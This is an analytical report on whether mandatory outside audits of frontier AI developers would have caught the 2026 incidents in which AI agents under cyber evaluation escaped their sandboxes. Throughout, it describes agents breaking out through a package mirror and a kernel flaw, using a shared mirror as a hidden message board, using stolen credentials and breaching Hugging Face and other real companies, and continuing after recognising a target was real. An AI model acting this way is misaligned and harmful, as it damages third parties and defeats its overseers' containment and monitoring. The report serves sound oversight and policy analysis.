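# Mandatory third-party security testing of frontier AI, and whether external audits would have caught the 2026 sandbox failures

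## Sandboxes, outside testing and what it means for an audit to catch a failure

Mandatory third-party security testing is a proposed legal duty for companies that develop frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable in existence. It would require these companies to let an outside body check their safety and security controls and report its findings.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal tests had got out of their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reached outside systems during security tests that the Israeli startup Irregular managed, according to the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER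 Act, which would subject developers to review by independent verification organisations (IVOs) (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A draft of the wider package had been public since early June, so the bill was not purely a reaction to the disclosure. OpenAI has since backed compulsory outside review (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

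Whether such a review would have prevented any of these break-ins depends on what the reviewers would have examined, and people use the word "testing" for checks on very different things.

### Why developers test with the safeguards off

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know the most it could do for a determined attacker. The finished product is a poor guide to that because it includes safeguards. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that monitors requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. If a tester runs a hacking exercise with the classifier on, it may stop the model partway, and the low score then reflects the classifier's intervention rather than the model's full ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for how outside audits of AI companies should work, calls the general problem "refusal contamination".

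In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI gives the same reason for running ExploitGym without its production classifiers. ExploitGym evaluates whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without cyber safeguards.

The safeguards removed for testing vary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models involved ran without classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack some or all of that training. OpenAI's models ran without the deployed cyber safeguards, the standing instructions models receive in its products, or the automatic review of risky actions.

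These layers may matter a great deal. After the breach, OpenAI wrote a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assignment. The rate fell to under one percent of the baseline when the model ran with the software and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. This figure is preliminary and is OpenAI's own, from a test it designed, so its exact size deserves some caution.

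A capability test removes most of these layers, and in a cyber test the model is also instructed to break into something. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, the model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine, using any method. The test environment is then the main barrier between the model and everyone else's computers. Anthropic acknowledges that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

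### A small test network

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a model that can execute commands and use software, on a test machine. The agent needs software libraries from public registries on the internet. To avoid connecting the test machine to the internet, the company sets up a package mirror, an internal server that downloads public software and supplies copies. A firewall lets the test machine connect only to the mirror, which can connect to the internet.

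The sandbox is the closed-off test machine. Containment is the wider set of controls that keep the agent inside it: the firewall, the credentials needed to use the mirror, the monitoring, and someone's ability to shut the system down.

Egress is traffic that leaves the environment. If the agent connects from the test machine straight to a website, that is direct egress, and the firewall should block it. If the agent gets the mirror to contact the website on its behalf, that is transitive egress, and the firewall may allow it because the mirror has permission to go outside. The mirror needs some of this access to fetch packages, but the access becomes a problem when the agent can make the mirror carry anything else. The company can then truthfully report that its test machine has no direct internet connection, even though the agent can reach the internet through the mirror. OpenAI drew this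 lesson from its own breach. The workloads had no direct internet access, but the restriction "proved insufficient" because they could reach shared services that did.

The example network can fail through a misconfiguration. An engineer might open the firewall for an afternoon to update the test machine and forget to close it. All the software works as designed, and the company still believes the machine is offline. The network can also fail through a zero-day, a flaw in the mirror's software that its maker does not know about and so has not patched. In that case, every setting may match company policy.

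Both kinds occurred in 2026. OpenAI's models exploited zero-days, while Anthropic's went out through what Anthropic calls an open path. Irregular insisted that its case was not a "sandbox escape", as Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That description is fair in a narrow sense, but the distinction does little to help the organisations affected.

An auditor can find the open firewall quickly by trying to reach a public website from the test machine. The zero-day is much harder to find because it isn't on any list of known flaws. But the auditor can spot the weakness in the design without finding the flaw, by asking what the agent could reach if somebody took over the mirror. If it could reach the internet, the design is weak whether or not anyone has yet found a way in. The company could then, for example, load the packages beforehand and disconnect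 the mirror while tests run.

Internet access during a test is not always a failure, because testers sometimes allow it. According to ComplexDiscovery, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately enabled it in a 2026 exercise and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents but no sandbox escape. Misbehaviour within the access testers have granted is a different problem from escaping the sandbox.

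### Four kinds of "testing"

A capability evaluation, such as ExploitGym or the capture-the-flag exercises, measures what a model can do. The evaluator designs tasks, runs the model on them and scores the results. This procedure doesn't examine the network the model runs on, so an evaluation can produce a valid score even on a machine connected to the internet. But that connection can also make the score invalid. OpenAI found that its agents were searching online for the solutions to ExploitGym tasks, which makes their results weak evidence of whether they could have solved the tasks themselves.

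A security test tries to break a system's defences. In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further work it turned them into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

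Over the same months, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It had access to helpful-only models, and OpenAI switched off selected protections so the testers could probe parts of the safeguards separately. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. This looks like strong work, but it targeted the product and its safeguards. OpenAI describes no examination of the networks where it runs its own evaluations.

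In an external audit, an outside body checks whether a company's controls and conduct meet criteria set in advance, then issues an opinion. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which covers any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation behind it. An audit may include both. For the example network, verification would mean checking the claim that the test machine cannot reach the internet, and evaluation would include judging whether one firewall and a shared mirror are adequate for a machine that runs hacking agents. The auditor can draw on logs, internal incident reports, staff interviews and walkthroughs, and can commission a security test as evidence.

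How reliable an audit opinion is depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and they think the top two, which aim to rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. An audit at any level can miss problems its criteria don't cover. The public may well expect it to catch those too, a mismatch that financial auditors call the expectations gap.

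A post-incident investigation reconstructs a failure that has already happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They studied why the models had behaved as they did, over a period that Redwood Research gives as June 26 to July 13. OpenAI separately investigated whether the firewall rules were adequate, with advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour.

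An investigation can't prevent the incident it examines, but it can uncover others. After OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three break-ins, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

### Who did the work in 2026, and on whose terms

Most outside reviewers had access because a company had granted it. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a body which describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government is not an independent evaluator. UK AISI's work with OpenAI is also voluntary. METR depends on the companies for early access to models and for computing credits.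 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Irregular stress-tests models for AI companies and supplies the environments in which the tests run. CyberScoop reported Irregular's own account that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in some of those environments. An outside tester can therefore be the source of a containment failure, so someone would have to audit the tester as well.

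Voluntary access has a drawback even when the reviewers are excellent. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. A legal duty could take some of those choices away from developers. Whether it would also catch more failures depends on what the law requires instead.

### Scope, timing, method and response

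An audit would have caught a failure if and only if it covered the weak control, took place before the harm, used a method that could reveal the weakness, and led the company to fix it.

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover internal uses of AI and information security as well as released products. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which a reviewer examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. A reviewer would make this error by taking a chatbot's clean security test as proof that the developer's research network is safe.

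To catch a failure, an audit must take place after the weakness appears and before the harm occurs. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, and OpenAI describes security gaps that open when several unrelated changes build up over a similar period.

An auditor's method matters most when the company is sincerely mistaken. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the internet path was open, so an auditor who interviewed both and read their documents would probably have recorded the same false belief. Anthropic says it would have helped to carefully validate every internet access path before the evaluations began.

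Response is up to the company. A finding that sits in a queue has not caught anything.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's auditor visits every January and reviews only released products. In March an engineer leaves an internal test server open to the internet, and in June an agent under evaluation uses the opening to get into a stranger's database. The audit misses the server because it is not a product. Adding test servers to the audit would not have been enough, because the January visit came before the server was exposed. An auditor who covered test servers and came in April would still pass this one if they relied on a network diagram that marked it "offline". An auditor who tried to load a web page from the server would find the problem at once. Even then, the agent would get out in June if the company scheduled the repair for the autumn.

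Real incidents allow less certainty, since nobody can rerun the events of July with an auditor present. OpenAI nevertheless says that if its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning had been running, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The conditions on scope, timing and method may well be met there, although OpenAI expanded the system after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The response condition is doubtful. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI has since tightened the rule, so that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm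 is false. Under the June practice, staff might have let the run continue even if they had been alerted to the breach earlier.

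## Which controls failed in the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had warnings both before and after the June 27 alert. Agents on its research network had been misusing the package mirror since April, and an internal team had seen some of this in May. Nearly everything known about those weeks comes from OpenAI, because METR and Redwood left the earlier training incidents out of their investigation. OpenAI has reason to understate its own lapses, but its account is damaging enough to be useful as evidence.

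### April to July

The mirror ran Artifactory, a package server made by the software company JFrog, on OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to it on April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on linked documents the agent couldn't open without internet access. The agent tried to break into the mirror to get online but failed, leaving a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the mirror became a message board for agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another.

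On May 26, agents used the mirror to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents with internet access they shouldn't have had.

In other May runs, where OpenAI allowed some web access, agents found publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for further web requests. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July breach. Still, agents were using other people's credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before agents broke into its servers, and OpenAI's web cache logged some of this activity.

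On June 11 OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model with access to the same mirror, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. This seems to be the model that later did most of the damage. On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the mirror. The monitoring tool raised its alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and, OpenAI writes, linked the activity to agents using the mirror both as a message board and as a way into the network, but they let the run continue.

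It continued for a week, until the load crashed the mirror late on July 4. Responders looking into the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs that something had taken full control of the mirror. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that had granted administrator rights and reported it to JFrog. A rebuilt mirror came online on July 6. Three attempts that day to reach outside addresses through it failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

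On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. They extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's production servers early on July 11, and by July 13 they had run commands on 41 of those servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's log contains more than 17,000 events. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the attempts failed.

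Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own anomaly detection. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to compromised systems on their own network. The next day they contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while cleaning up its own incident, which is how OpenAI discovered that it had been the attacker. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21.

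### The mirror as a way out

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" in which the only permitted network access was installing packages through the mirror. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the mirror had internet access "for the limited purpose of downloading and installing packages", but that limit needed a firewall rule to enforce it. The agents used the mirror to reach arbitrary outside addresses, so whatever stood between the mirror and the internet cannot have confined it to package registries.

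Any competent audit method could have revealed this weakness. A document review would have needed only a network diagram showing the mirror's outside connection. A configuration inspection would have been more reliable, because it would have shown which outside addresses the firewall let the mirror contact. In a security test, OpenAI could have given the testers control of the mirror and asked them to reach the internet from it. This would have tested the design without requiring them to find a zero-day first. From May 26, the incident records would have shown the weakness being exploited, if the auditor had access to them.

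An audit would more likely have failed on scope, because the mirror served internal research and an auditor of released products would not have looked at it. Timing is less of a concern, since the mirror had its outside connection before agents began misusing it, though OpenAI doesn't say how long before.

Even if an audit had identified the weakness, OpenAI might have logged the finding without acting on it. Many workloads needed packages and some needed to browse, and OpenAI says its controls balanced security and utility according to its understanding of the threat at the time. An auditor who reported in March that the mirror was a single point of failure would have been asking OpenAI to slow its research to guard against something no model had yet done.

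### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI gave many research workloads the same credential for the mirror. That credential let the agents build their first message board without exploiting a software flaw. On June 26, they started from the same credential and turned ordinary access into administrator rights.

OpenAI's event table lists this as a "reader" credential, but agents posted files with it. An auditor who relied on documents would have learned that the workloads shared a credential, which is worth a finding in itself, but the word "reader" might have reassured them. Logging in with the credential and trying to save a file would have shown within a minute or so that it allowed more than reading. Inspecting the permission settings should also have shown this, unless the server's behavior didn't match its settings.

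The shared credential would have been easy to fix, since OpenAI removed it from new workloads within two days of opening its July 5 incident.

Rebuilding the mirror didn't help much. On July 8 the agents created a new message board on it, this time without logging in, because the server still accepted some write requests from anyone on the network. The larger problem was that agents meant to be isolated from each other could all write to the same place. An auditor who reported only the shared credential would have prompted a sensible repair but left that problem unfixed. A security test that put two agents in separate sandboxes and asked one to leave a message for the other would have checked for it directly.

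### Flaws nobody knew about

The agents exploited several zero-days in the mirror software over June and July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) counts eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes for JFrog's patched version. OpenAI's models found some of these during the review that followed the breach.

A document review or a configuration inspection would have passed the software as correctly installed, so only security testing could have caught the flaws. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the incident, but it doesn't say how, and its testing missed the flaws. A better test might have found some of them. The later review is decent evidence that a determined tester could have found flaws in the mirror, at least with access to models like OpenAI's.

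But hardly any outside tester would get the budget to search a package server as hard as the agents did. METR puts the number of agents launched in the July experiments in the tens of thousands. A test would also have helped only if it found the flaw the agents later used, or if the report prompted a change that made that flaw irrelevant.

The repairs of July 5 and 6 are the closest the record comes to showing how OpenAI would have responded to an audit finding. The responders had proof of an administrator-level compromise, which is stronger evidence than almost anything an auditor would bring. OpenAI quickly closed the known hole, told the vendor, tightened access and restarted. The agents escaped through a different flaw about two days after the rebuilt mirror came online. If an auditor had found the June flaw in the spring and OpenAI had responded in the same way, the audit would probably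 only have delayed the escape. To prevent it, the finding would have had to lead OpenAI to cut the mirror's internet connection, or at least severely restrict it.

### Weak walls around the machine

A sandbox should contain an agent even if the agent takes complete control of the software inside it. On July 9, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine surrounding their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound firewall blocked it, so the agent went through the mirror instead.

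This failure probably wasn't decisive, since agents had already reached the internet the day before. Stronger isolation with the same mirror might mostly have changed the agents' route. The failure mattered more on July 19, when agents took over the machine underneath the mirror and then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The failure is still the easiest one here for an auditor to catch, because the agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A routine scan compares installed versions with published flaws and would have listed it. The flaw was recent, though, and many well-run companies take some time to patch.

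On July 1 an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a public talk on how to build sandboxes for agents. The Stack reports that he warned of models trying to take over their host in an "overzealous" attempt to help. It says he recommended microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel, over ordinary containers, which share one. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* also says that containers do not provide containment.

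The Stack concluded in July, from what OpenAI had disclosed by then, that the sandbox design had not been the problem. That conclusion looks too generous given the August technical report. After the breach, OpenAI required every workload in the research environment to use a microVM, so some probably had not been using one. An auditor who read Bhardwaj's slides could have been impressed, but a configuration inspection would have had to list the workloads and check which ones used microVMs.

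### Warnings that stopped too low

The remaining failure involved people. Someone at OpenAI knew about the message board in late May, and the June 27 responders also knew about it. Yet OpenAI says the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July 5 response. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what they had read.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* interprets the record as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI comes close to agreeing. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the summary it published the same day uses "should" instead of "could".

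Only a review of incident records, backed by interviews, could have revealed this failure. The June 27 alert almost certainly left a ticket, and an auditor reading it would have learned that agents under test were moving through the network and that staff had let them continue. The May observation would have been harder to find. OpenAI doesn't say whether or where the team recorded it, and an auditor who asked for security incidents might not have been shown it, because agents leaving each other notes during training isn't obviously a security incident. OpenAI concedes that this sort of behaviour doesn't always fit its categories.

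Older records may also exist. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. This account is second-hand, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal correspondence could have checked it.

OpenAI's staff already had the facts, so an external auditor would have added little knowledge. The advantage of an audit is that its report normally goes to senior people, whom these facts had not reached. But an audit probably would not have come in time, because only two weeks passed between the June 27 ticket and the breach.

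### Tasks with no known solution

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there.

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, and the effect of difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of time, because agents worked longer on hard tasks and OpenAI found that agents using more reasoning were more likely to join the board. But the May incidents also began with tasks that nobody could have completed as set, so the pattern is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one benchmark.

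An auditor could have asked OpenAI for a list of the unsolved tasks. OpenAI ran the test itself and had the results. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the benchmark's maintainers had no part in running the test. The dataset's creators have said that some tasks may be impossible, and Willison (2026) dates the ExploitGym paper to May 11, two months before the breach.

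A containment auditor probably wouldn't have requested the solve rates, because such an auditor checks firewalls and credentials on the assumption that the agent will try to get past them, and has no reason to ask why it would try. An auditor of evaluation quality might well have asked for the solve rates, but would have read a 22 percent failure rate as a sign of a demanding benchmark, which is what OpenAI wanted. To recognize the safety problem, someone had to compare the solve rates with the May incidents. An audit covering both research practice and security, with good access to records, could have made that comparison, but it would be unwise to count on it.

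Even a perfect finding would have had limited effect, because removing the unsolved tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to look for a way out of the sandbox, but the way out would still have existed.

### How often an auditor would have arrived in time

Agents first got online through the mirror on May 26 and broke into Hugging Face 46 days later, on July 11. If an inspection would have helped during those 46 days, and audits happen at regular intervals unrelated to events at the company, the chance of one falling in that period is 46 divided by the number of days between audits, provided they are more than 46 days apart. That is about 25 percent for six-monthly audits (46/182.5) and about 13 percent for annual audits (46/365).

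Those figures are too low for the design weaknesses. The mirror's outside connection and the shared credential existed before anyone misused them, so an auditor could have objected to both without evidence of misuse. Counting from April 20, when agents first wrote to the mirror, gives a window of 82 days and nearly doubles the chance that an audit would have fallen within it. If the weakness had existed for a full year, even an annual audit would certainly have taken place during that time.

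They are too high in other respects. An auditor can visit and miss the weakness, so the chance of a visit has to be multiplied by the chance of detection. The company also needs time to receive the report and fix the weakness, so a visit in the last week before the breach would have been too late to prevent it.

| Period in which a visit would help | Annual audit | Six-monthly audit | Annual, half of visits detect | Six-monthly, half of visits detect |
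|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 to July 11 (46 days) | 13% | 25% | 6% | 13% |
| The same, less 30 days for report and repair (16 days) | 4% | 9% | 2% | 4% |
| April 20 to July 11 (82 days) | 22% | 45% | 11% | 22% |
| A full year before the breach | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The 50 percent detection rate and the 30 days are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for audits of this kind. The 75 percent in the last row also applies only if the second visit is independent of the first. If the same team comes back with the same checklist, it will tend to miss the same things, and the true figure would be closer to 50 percent. The percentages also leave out the possibility that a company receives the finding and does nothing.

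The row in the table matters more than the frequency of audits. Doubling the number of audits at best doubles the chance of catching a short-lived problem. An auditor who can recognise a bad design before anyone exploits it moves from the top row towards the bottom one.

Timing could also have misled an auditor. On July 6 the mirror had just been rebuilt, and a tester who made a few simple attempts to reach the internet through it would presumably have failed, as did the three attempts OpenAI recorded that day. The auditor would have recorded a pass, but the agents were online about 35 hours after the last of those attempts.

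Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, makes a related criticism in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He argues that OpenAI relied on a static assessment made at the start of a long test, when it should have reassessed each time an agent acquired a new capability. Applied to audits, his argument favours tying some checks to events. A rule requiring an outside check before testing restarts after a serious compromise would certainly have triggered one on July 6 or 7. That check would still have needed an auditor who looked past the successful repairs and asked why the mirror could reach the internet at all.

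### More alarms, or no mirror

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but that alert could still have come after the agents escaped the sandbox. The agents were back on the internet on July 8, three days before they got into Hugging Face's servers, so an alarm on July 9 would fit OpenAI's claim.

Before the breach, OpenAI was running its reasoning monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it says they did not run on these evaluations. An external audit looks promising for this narrow problem, because an auditor could have found the gap by asking for a list of the activities the monitors covered, and closing it would have been comparatively easy.

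Outside critics have focused on the design. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving agents a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for installing software. He suggested having people or separate agents fetch the packages and put them in a read-only location. He also asked why OpenAI hadn't made outbound traffic impossible, for instance with a data diode, a device that physically lets data through in only one direction.

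In July, Keirstead thought that the only monitoring of the environment had been recordings of the models' output. OpenAI's later account shows that this was wrong, or at least premature, since it includes security alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. The correction supports his larger argument, though, because there were alerts before the breach and the testing continued.

A breach can also compromise monitoring. The 956 stored secrets that agents read on July 19 included sensor credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not indicate that the agents used them to keep the tool from detecting activity, and monitors that read a model's reasoning are a separate system. Still, the exposure suggests that auditors should be slow to accept monitoring as compensation for bad network design.

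Keirstead says little about the drawbacks of his alternative, fetching packages in advance. This is simple when the testers know what a task requires, but much harder across large training runs with many kinds of task, where a missing file can lead an agent to look for a way out, as happened in May. That objection is much weaker for a cyber evaluation with a fixed list of 898 tasks. After the breach, OpenAI removed the mirror from the research environment.

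## Failures in test environments run by outside evaluators

Removing the mirror changed only OpenAI's own research network. Outside evaluators test models on their own networks, with many of the same safeguards switched off. During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations from test environments that Irregular had built. In late July, agents that UK AISI was testing also targeted real people and projects, but UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

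### Four developers and one evaluator

Anthropic has published the most detail. The three incidents it found in July took place over six runs, all capture-the-flag exercises. Each time, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, and the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional company's name. In each of these runs, it concluded that the company was real but continued. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data, the most serious impact Anthropic identified. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including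 one at a security company, whose credentials Claude used to get further into its infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that all four happened in tests by the same evaluation partner, where a configuration error left the internet connected. The January incident is therefore the earliest known case from Irregular's environments.

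OpenAI heard about its own case from Irregular on July 29. Its models had also been given a capture-the-flag task and told they had no internet access. OpenAI (2026) says that one of them exploited a basic security weakness to attack a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, and then used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's data.

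Meta has said much less. According to a CNN report that Willison quotes, it confirmed that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" gave one of its models internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. Mann first reported the story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. One of Mann's unnamed sources said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the company's internal systems.

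Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May. One had the same name as the fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password there. In the other two cases, Gemini searched the web for the fictional name and found public repositories containing other companies' credentials, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes. Google knew about the break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said they didn't warrant public disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. But Gemini was already inside protected systems by then, so containment had failed in all three cases.

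### One scenario or several

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* centres on an exercise that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name. They normally check that such names don't belong to a real company or website, but this one matched a little-known real domain, which they missed. The instructions gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. The model stayed inside that network in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it went to the real domain instead, which it could reach because the test environment was connected to the internet.

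Irregular says that every disclosure after July 30 refers to "the same underlying issue" and that it came from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Anthropic's account deserves more weight because it describes the scenarios, and they plainly differ. The Mythos 5 incident, for example, began with a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which named a software package that did not exist.

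| Case | When it happened | Did the fictional name match a real domain? | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | Unclear | Own records, August |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | April or later | Yes | Own review, July 24 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | April or later | No | Own review, July 24 |
| Anthropic, research model | April or later | No | Own review, July 24 |
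| OpenAI | Not given | Yes | From Irregular, July 29 |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | From Irregular, late July |
| Google, first company | May | Yes | From Irregular, late July |
| Google, other two companies | May | No, but searches for the name led there | From Irregular, late July |

The Opus 4.7 incident, OpenAI's case and the first company in Google's case fit Irregular's scenario closely. The other two companies in Google's case probably fit too, since Gemini reached them by searching for the fictional name. Meta's case may also fit, because Irregular says the incident involved several customers. The Mythos 5 and research-model incidents do not fit, though they also involved an open connection.

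The internet connection was the more serious mistake, because the name would have done no harm on a sealed network. A unique name alone would have spared one company, but the agents in Anthropic's other incidents found other companies.

Why the connection was open is less clear. Irregular calls it unintentional but also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* takes this to mean that the access was permitted so that the test could measure offensive skill. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic call it a misconfiguration, though Anthropic also blames a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Perhaps some exercises were meant to be online and others weren't, and nobody had written down which. Irregular's plans suggest this, since it wants a clearer process for agreeing on each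 exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers.

An auditor can count an open connection as a fault only if a document says it should be closed. Here the prompts would have been enough, because they told the models there was no internet access.

### A connection test before each run

A tester who tried to load a public website from Irregular's environment would probably have found the problem within minutes. Anthropic describes live internet access on "the machines that Claude accessed" during the exercises, so a tester who checked only the machine where the agent started might have missed an opening on another.

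Checking target names would also have taken little effort. Irregular's background check depended on somebody recognising the domain, whereas an automatic lookup would show whether even an obscure domain was registered. Irregular points out that this result can go out of date, because people register new domains all the time. Evaluators could avoid the problem by registering the names themselves. The same precaution would work for software packages. If Irregular had already owned the missing package's name on PyPI, Claude could not have published anything under it.

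Reading transcripts afterwards is a much weaker method. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them. Six of the 141,006 runs contained a break-in, so a random sample of a share *s* of the runs has about a 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶ chance of including at least one. That is 6 percent for a 1 percent sample and 47 percent for a 10 percent sample. The reviewer also has to recognise the break-in, which is hard when every transcript records an attempted attack. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

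A reviewer is more likely to catch the problem by looking for any sign of an internet connection instead of a completed break-in, since more runs presumably contain such signs. When Anthropic did this on July 23, it found suspicious transcripts that day, halted all its cyber evaluations, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. Its earlier reviews seem to have failed mainly because nobody asked whether the environment was online.

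Periodic audits are hard to time because Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, with settings that vary between experiments. An auditor who inspected the environment in March could say little about the one Irregular set up in May. But the known cases run from January to at least May, so the practice that allowed them lasted for months, and a half-yearly audit had a fair chance of finding a case. It would be safer for the evaluator to test the connection before every run and for the auditor to confirm that it does.

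The company's response looks like the easiest condition to meet. Closing an unwanted connection takes almost no effort, and both companies acted quickly once they knew. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is now expanding its manual review of what models do during tests and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Getting a connection closed would be harder if the evaluator wanted it for realism.

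Most audits would have failed on scope. An auditor of Anthropic would ordinarily examine Anthropic's systems, not Irregular's. Anthropic's own security work had the same gap. In April the company began a security drive that moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

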